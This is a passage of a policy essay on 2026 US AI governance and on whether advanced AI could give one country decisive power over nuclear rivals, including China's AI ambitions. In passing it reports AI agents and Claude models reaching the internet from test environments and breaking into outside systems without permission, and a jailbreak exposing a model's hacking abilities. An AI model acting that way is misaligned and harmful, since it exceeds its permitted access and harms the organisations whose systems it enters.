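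Trump signed an order after all on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as narrower than the May version, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The clearest change is in the review period. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If Trump had objected to the length of the delay, someone weighing security against speed would accept this sort of compromise. The change fits less well with the idea that he simply hates regulation, although he might not consider a voluntary scheme to be regulation.

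The order covers only some of the dangers AI could pose. It directs agencies to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities", protect federal networks, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their defences. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures all address threats from people with bad intentions. The order contains no test for whether a model will obey its developer, and no plan for an AI system that breaks into computers without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did the following month.

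### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Less than two weeks after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw one. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, reports that researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model for wider commercial use. The jailbreak might let Fable's users access the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Amodei refused, and Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision". The Commerce Department then placed export controls on both Mythos and Fable.

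The controls forced Anthropic to disable Mythos for all users for about two weeks. The Commerce Department relaxed them on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after the company had strengthened its safeguards.

The June action is difficult to reconcile with the fear Trump cited in May, that voluntary reviews might slow American companies, because it stopped customers from using one of the best American models. It does make sense for officials who fear foreign access, since a Chinese spy or company could also use a jailbroken model. The administration had shown a similar concern on 30 April, when, according to the law firm Jones Walker, it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. Keeping a model away from a rival protects a lead, so an advocate of racing could support these measures without accepting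 any need for restraint.

Politics may explain some of the controls' severity. Kahn writes that the company had refused to flatter the president and had hired several former Biden officials. One administration official told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed a letter saying that other models already offered the abilities the jailbreak exposed, which would mean the controls went further than the danger required.

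But OpenAI also held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest individual donor to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. Officials therefore seem to have had a real security concern that they applied to political allies too, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

Trump talked about the dispute more as a problem with a company than with its technology. In an interview that aired on 19 June, while the controls were still in force, a journalist asked whether he still considered Anthropic and Amodei a threat to national security. He answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe" (Burg, 2026, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*). He thought the company had responded responsibly to the government's request.

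### From July to the argument over a "DMV for AI"

The OpenAI incident in July was the first good test of how the administration would respond to an accident. Semafor reported that Trump then raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. This would suggest that he took accident risk seriously, but Semafor didn't quote him or describe a specific measure, so its report shows at most that he was briefly open to the idea.

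Sacks, by contrast, attacked Amodei's support for regulation in August, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences, and many Americans associate it with long queues. Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would leave models waiting for approval and would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". He also accused Amodei of regulatory capture, by which he meant using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

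Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or less capable models. That reasonably answers the charge of regulatory capture, at least for those rules. Kahn answered the point about China by noting that the country already has some stricter AI laws than the United States, including rules on labelling AI-generated content. This reply is weaker, because labelling content takes far less time than waiting for permission to release a model.

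Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". This was a notable concession about how powerful AI might become, since he had called AGI overhyped a year earlier. He was still worried about people, specifically a few companies and officials who might control AI together. That fear is sensible, but spreading AI among more owners doesn't help if the systems themselves can't be trusted. After Amodei published his detailed legislative plan in November, Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

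### The September posts

After Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, Sam Altman wrote in support that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On 13 September, while visiting Ireland, Trump described people who wanted to slow down AI as a negative force. On 14 September he published a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump as writing that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also wrote that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country had. Raw Story's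 *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that he later repeated the charge and declared himself the nation's "Hoax Buster".

Trump also compared fears about AI with climate change, the investigation into his links with Russia, and his two impeachments. He claimed that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but didn't say where Xi had announced it (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). In a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put on speaker during a podcast interview, he and Huang agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

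In the posts, Trump denied outright the risk of losing control of AI, which no senior official had done so bluntly in 2025. The posts are hard to take literally. If every harm people fear from AI were a hoax, the administration would have had no reason to pull Mythos from the market in June, and there would be no need for a strong president to guard against AI. In the same posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

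Trump's attack on the companies doesn't fit with Sacks's either. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit. If Trump is right about the cost, the warnings deserve more attention, since the executives would be speaking against their own interests.

Stan reports that Vance and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, backed the president. According to a headline on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares news coverage, Vance suspects a "Trojan Horse". That phrase suggests he doubts the motives of people who want regulation, but he could doubt them and still think the danger is real. The headline is therefore weak evidence that his view has changed since May 2025, when he took the possibility of AI getting out of control seriously enough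 to discuss a pause. Vance and Johnson's support for the president during an election campaign is also weak evidence of what they privately believe about AI.

### A "morally binding" accord

Two weeks later, Trump signed a document about the danger he had called a hoax. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

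1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

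The concern about unintended hacking had become much more concrete by then. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

The accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, a reaction that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day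 of accelerating ambition*, interprets as "mission accomplished".

Someone who considers a Chinese victory the greater danger could sign the accord, because it doesn't require anyone to wait or give any official the power to stop a training run. Someone who dismisses the risks of AI and wants to calm the public could sign it too. The accord would be stronger evidence of Trump's beliefs if he had given up something he valued to sign it.

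On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials who talk about leading in super intelligence may now mean only ordinary AI products, so the phrase is no longer evidence that they expect AI to be decisive.

### What explains Trump's decisions

The measures differ in which danger they addressed and how much time they could cost American developers.

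| Measure | Main danger addressed | Possible delay | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Cyberattacks by people | Up to 90 days before release | No |
| June order | Cyberattacks by people | Up to 30 days before sharing with trusted partners | No |
| June export controls | Access to hacking abilities through a jailbreak | About two weeks off the market | Yes |
| September accord | Misuse, misalignment and unintended hacking | None specified | No |

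The administration imposed mandatory measures only against misuse and foreign access. Its one measure on misaligned AI was voluntary and required no delay. These choices are consistent with taking AI seriously as a weapon people could use, but not treating loss of control as a reason to slow down. The June decisions fit that position especially well, and the position is narrower than the denial in Trump's posts.

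It is less clear whether Trump privately accepts that AI could escape control. He may not believe it. That would explain his comparison with climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and his agreement with Huang. It doesn't explain why he considered more controls in July, unless the news coverage worried him more than the incident did.

Alternatively, he may have thought that losing to China was the greater danger but expressed this by denying the risks of AI. He mentioned China both when he cancelled the May order and when he attacked the calls for a slowdown in September. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) also reports that he said the United States must keep its lead. A politician who thinks a slowdown would give that lead to China might find the word "hoax" more effective than an honest account of the risks on each side.

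This explanation has two problems. Someone who considered a Chinese lead worse than a catastrophe would probably not have allowed Nvidia's chip sales to China in January. And after July, as companies reported more cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems, he moved from talking about controls to calling the danger a hoax. Someone ranking the risks might still have chosen to race, but would have had less reason to dismiss the danger in September than in July.

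Economic motives fit the posts better. Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He also complained that Google planned to build in Finland because American permits were hard to get, and said he wanted the company to change its mind. Finland is not a rival in the race to superintelligence, so this complaint was about investment. Technology shares fell that Monday morning as investors considered the prospect of a slower build-out, which gave him an immediate reason to reassure them.

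The administration's decisions are harder to explain by elections, because voters and donors wanted different things. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. Trump's supporters were divided. Days before he cancelled the May order, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the MAGA movement had urged him to make testing compulsory. But AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc. in 2025, including Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million.

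Calling the danger a hoax therefore made little electoral sense, though it may have pleased donors. Electoral motives explain the accord more easily, since Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections and it let him show concern without asking the companies to slow down.

Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the president may not have had a settled view, and describe a policy that depends on whomever he spoke to last. A few phone calls changed his mind in May, Bessent's side got most of what it wanted in June, and the OpenAI incident made him consider controls in July. If they are right, no single belief explains everything he did. The most plausible reading is probably that Trump doesn't take loss of control seriously, responds to misuse when officials bring him a specific case, and wants investment in AI to continue. China gives him a good argument for a position he would likely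 hold anyway.

### Advisers and agencies

Trump's advisers disagreed more than his posts suggest. Bessent worked on the cyber danger from April. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he belonged to a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the May order signed. His recorded warnings concern banks and hacking, so they don't show that he feared loss of control, but he was willing to press a leading American company to withdraw a product.

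In the spring, two days before Trump cancelled the order, Vance said that the president wanted to win the AI race against every other country, and also that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation". This comes close to ranking the two goals, though he didn't say how much the administration should give up for safety or what sort of danger he had in mind. By 29 September he was emphasising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

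The agencies treated powerful AI as both a threat and a tool. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with leading companies to test their models before release. The June order gave further work to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was meanwhile trying to adopt AI as fast as it could. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Earlier in the year it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The danger officials saw in that dispute was that a supplier might limit what the armed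 forces could do with AI.

The June order sets the threshold for a covered frontier model by hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was only average at hacking would not qualify for government review. Under the September accord, the company that built it would be responsible for finding the problem and deciding whether to stop.

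## Whether AI would give one country decisive power

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race and Amodei now wants it to slow down, but both expect advanced AI to let the country that has it dominate others. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument. If this premise is wrong, the best reason for racing no longer holds, nor does the best reason for some of the warnings against it.

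For AI to give one country decisive power by the route these writers describe, four things have to happen:

1. AI improves in a sudden leap, which turns a small lead into a large one.
2. The lead lasts long enough to use, even though rivals copy, steal or rediscover the leader's methods.
3. The leader turns better software into military force, which includes weapons, sensors and people trained to use them.
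4. That force defeats the nuclear deterrent of any rival that has one.

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the chance of all four at about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the combined chance is about 6 per cent. These illustrative numbers show that a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

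### Disarming a nuclear power

The evidence on this step is the most detailed because specialists have studied nuclear deterrence for decades. In November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that deterrence depends on a "second-strike capability". This is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. An attacker could remove it by destroying every enemy weapon at once, by cutting the networks that carry the order to launch, or by shooting down any missiles that survived.

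Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might enable a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, systems that pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile shield. They call the result a "strategic monopoly" on power.

#### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy pointed out that a searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean and that seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could patrol continuously. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed even one submarine would fail.

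Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the best case that AI could overcome these problems. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large network of radar satellites to spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would use laser pulses to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them.

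The radar part of this plan looks weak. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect those if it were already pointed at the right spot, but its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, so a captain can evade the radar by going slow and deep. Drones that detect a submarine as it leaves port and follow it seem a more serious threat.

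Most of this evidence is about American submarines, though. China has fewer, they carry fewer warheads, and Western analysts generally consider them noisier. It would therefore be easier for the United States to threaten China's submarines than for China to threaten American ones.

#### Mobile missiles

China and Russia also put long-range missiles on vehicles that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these, because the task is to spot a known pattern in an enormous number of images. Winter-Levy noted that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so other countries have plenty of pictures to train a system on. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes an argument that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with surveillance drones, could track the launchers in real time.

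Fetter and Sankaran explain that satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies, which they have only about 30 per cent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but has been very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a network of 21 radar satellites that would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion over 20 years and could have observed any given place only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite of the 2007 design. Hundreds or thousands of them could observe the ground persistently. But each covers about a hundredth as much area, so the new satellites survey at most about twice as much ground for the same money.

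Hiding missiles is also cheap. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a nuclear missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary lorry, when hundreds of thousands of such lorries were on Soviet roads. A defender could also set up hundreds of fake radio transmitters for every real one, cover roads with netting, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. It might keep its best countermeasures secret until a war, which would leave an attacker unsure whether its tracking software would still work.

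#### Command systems

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation. Leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground are safe from most attacks, but they still have to send orders. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

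Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They note that the weapons are old technology with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed, but a government worried about them could let more officers launch without permission from the top, or set weapons to fire automatically if contact was lost. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. New technology can also protect command networks in safer ways. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 small communications satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and an attacker would struggle to destroy enough of them.

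#### Doing it all at once

An attacker would have to defeat submarines, mobile launchers, missile silos and command systems within minutes of each other. Pimpale argues that this has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so maintaining a deterrent is cheaper than blocking it. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the country with the missile shield.

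But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile it stops. A much richer country might accept that, but it would hardly be decisive. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spent between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on production and the rest on research, engineering and administration. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects AI to lower production costs too, since they include the work of engineers and inspectors, but the costs of welding, materials and launches would remain.

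No attacker could rehearse such a strike, either. Lalwani imagined officials telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe them enough to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Recent public estimates put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, so a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave about 30. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

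Even if deterrence holds, AI could make it less stable. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a RAND finding that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might undermine a country's sense of security. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the same point about systems that could reliably find submarines. A country could therefore gain an advantage too small to dominate its rivals but large enough to frighten them into dangerous precautions.

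A nuclear power that keeps improving its defences will probably keep its deterrent. The main uncertainty is how much time it would have. Winter-Levy said the important comparison is between how fast AI creates new threats and how fast governments respond. A country would see a rival's thousands of new satellites or interceptors long before they were all in place, but better software for analysing existing intelligence would be invisible and could leave the country exposed without its knowledge.

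### How a general technology becomes power

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that there is no single AI race to win and that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance. The United States leads in the best models and in computing power, while China could lead in cheap systems for export and in putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country is ahead in different areas.

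Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Countries compete to invent the best AI, use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, use it across their economies, and supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks they should avoid. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl compared AI to electricity because people will build it into almost everything.

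The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, widely through their economies, even if others had led in invention. The gains take decades because workers have to learn new skills and companies have to reorganise. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied this history to armed forces, and *Against racing to AGI* summarises their conclusion that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in the robotics needed to mass-produce them has been fairly slow.

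Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify an AI model for classified work. He cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If a country's lead is shorter than the time it takes to get a model into service, its soldiers may be using a model no better than what its rival already has.

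This argument is good for technologies that people have to adopt, but weaker for AI that can do some of the adopting itself. A system that designs factories, writes training manuals and tests its own software could shorten the delays Ding describes. A government could also drop its certification rules in an emergency, but it would find it much harder to speed up mining, power station construction or the training of units that have to fight together.

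Overwhelming technology doesn't always produce obedience. Winter-Levy noted that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. But those enemies were fighting on their own ground against a country that could accept defeat and leave, so the wars are weaker evidence of what a government could extract with a credible threat of destruction.

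### Keeping the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that AI is decisive only against a rival that is far behind. If they are right, the leader has to get many steps ahead to gain decisive power, and its rivals have several ways to prevent that.

A rival could catch up through ordinary imitation. If each extra unit of computing power and data improves AI by less than the one before, the leader has to spend heavily for a small improvement while a follower advances cheaply. Distillation also helps the follower. A rival could also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months. A thief would still need the chips and skills to run the stolen model and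 improve it.

Graylin notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and expects leads in software to be shorter because software is much harder to guard than uranium. He gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities a public OpenAI model soon matched. But both companies are American, so the example is little evidence that a Chinese laboratory could do the same.

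The writer Dan Wang also compares AI to the atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. He writes that America would not obviously keep a monopoly unless its advantage were decisive immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy essay, adds that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the United States was already fighting for total victory. He finds it less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

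An advocate of racing can fairly answer that four years was a long time, and that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union because its leaders chose not to. A government with sole access to superintelligence for four years could do a great deal with it, and one less restrained than Truman's might. But the current American lead in AI is a matter of months, so the answer works only if a lead of months in AI matters as much as a lead of years did in nuclear weapons.

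### The reply from recursive self-improvement

Believers in decisive power disagree most with the sceptics about whether the history of technology is a good guide to AI. Sceptics such as Kahl, Ding and Graylin reason from how technologies spread in the past, when people did all the research. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a government with a self-improving AI would soon use it to automate military research, and might get years, decades or centuries ahead of its rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If either is right, history is a poor guide, because no follower has ever had to catch up with a leader moving that fast.

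A leap in AI would not automatically bring a leap in weapons, because developing weapons also requires physical experiments, factories and tests. But a large enough leap in AI would make all of those steps easier. The leading country would widen its lead before rivals could copy its advances, and it could look for new ways to find submarines or break into command networks.

By late 2026 there was some evidence about whether such a leap had begun, and it didn't all agree.

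In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and investment.

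In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could help a company release models sooner without making each year's progress larger, or the company's work could have changed between the two dates. But an index that the company tracks over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and "a major factor" could mean almost any amount.

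The clearest sign of acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Decisive power would require much faster progress. In the Gulf War, the example Aschenbrenner relies on, the winning side's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. To turn a six-month lead into 20 years of ordinary progress, a country would need research in both AI and weapons to run 40 times faster than normal.

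On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated this number.

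Both sides can cite Kaplan's findings, which make a sudden leap somewhat more likely but a lasting monopoly somewhat less likely. If ideas matter more than the size of a training run, AI researchers could speed up progress without waiting for new data centres. But ideas are also easier to steal or rediscover than a data centre is to build, so a rival with fewer chips could train an equally good model. Kaplan also considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. That favours the United States, which has much more of it, but it also limits how fast even a very clever automated researcher could make progress.

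The evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research at some companies. It doesn't show that a leap has begun, but it can't rule one out. A process that doubles its own speed looks modest at first, and DeepMind's steady index covers a period when people were still involved in 88 per cent of the work. If that share fell quickly while the index started to climb, the case for a leap would become much stronger.

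### Planning for eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, has suggested that governments shouldn't bet on any one answer. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the most advanced AI. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, each with its own policy.

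| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | Is China racing? | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project; seek talks on loss of control |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead and go slowly enough for safety to keep up |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively; prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build safeguards |
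| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily for the long term |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make trusted systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and check how badly the policy would fail in the other worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds of each world were changing.

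The argument for an all-out race fits only World 1 of the eight. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman think an agreement on restraint would be worth considering, although they expect it to be fragile. The eight worlds aren't equally likely, so the chance of being in World 1 isn't necessarily one in eight. But an advocate of racing has to defend three separate predictions, and a policy that is right in World 1 could be wasteful or harmful in the others.

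The approach has two weaknesses. It includes no estimate of how likely each world is, so two officials can use the same table to defend opposite policies. The table also leaves out whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss that danger, but would add it as a separate question only once superintelligence seemed within reach, when there might be little time left to plan. In a 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, but said he found recursive self-improvement hard to grasp.

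The most useful test in the framework is whether a policy can be reversed. If its forecast turns out to be wrong, a government can cancel a research programme or relax an export control, but it would have much more trouble calling off a race after its rival had joined.

### If AI is powerful but not decisive

Goldstein and Salib describe what a country would lose by losing the AI race, even if AI transformed economies and armies but never let one country disarm another. Nuclear weapons deter only those attacks that a country would risk its own destruction to stop. American weapons didn't prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would start a nuclear war over it. If China led in AI, its conventional forces might win wars of that kind. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion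 in the South China Sea. The United States would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

Falling behind would be a serious defeat, but the country would keep its government, laboratories and deterrent, and could recover most of what it had lost. Avoiding that defeat would not be worth a substantial risk of catastrophe.

The United States would still have ordinary reasons to compete. Kahl points out that China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure, probably to use in a war, and worries that Chinese models would carry the Communist Party's values into other countries. A government with these concerns would improve its cyber defences, get useful AI into its agencies sooner and help American companies sell abroad. Wang wants the United States to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and help workers use AI. A 90-day delay before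 a company uses its newest model for research would barely affect these measures.

Taiwan is the main exception, because if China conquered the island while the United States was temporarily behind in AI, the conquest would be very hard to reverse. To deter China, the United States would need good models as well as drones, missiles, ships, and commanders who know how to use AI.

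## Whether China is racing and would keep an agreement

People who oppose an American slowdown usually say that China would keep going anyway. That objection combines three claims: that China is racing now, that it would race even if the United States did not, and that it would cheat on any agreement. Each claim needs its own evidence, because China might start racing only after it saw an American breakthrough, or might be racing hard now and still keep an agreement that inspectors could check.

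### What China is trying to build

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (June 2026), he said Chinese leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to spread it through factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government offices. They treated computers and the internet in much the same way. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, but Chan doesn't think it is their overriding goal.

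China's published policy fits this description. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set rising targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI agents and smart devices, exceeding 90 per cent by 2030. The council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 sounds more like a race, but a government can want to lead an industry without trying to build a superintelligence. A government that hoped to surprise its rivals with a superintelligence, though, would leave that goal out of its published plans.

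China's handling of American chips is better evidence, because turning them down slows its AI progress. In 2025 China rejected imports of Nvidia's H20 chips, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Trump then allowed sales of the more powerful H200. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide the future would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to progress more slowly now in return for independence from American suppliers.

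Chinese companies may be in more of a hurry than their government. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new paying subscribers for Kimi K3 because it was short of chips, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November.

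Rendall and colleagues add that they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish much of their research and let anyone download their models, which doesn't fit well with pursuing a monopoly. But this openness is also a sensible way for a follower to win users, and China might stop if it took the lead. Beijing already limits what foreign companies can acquire, and has blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus for about $2 billion.

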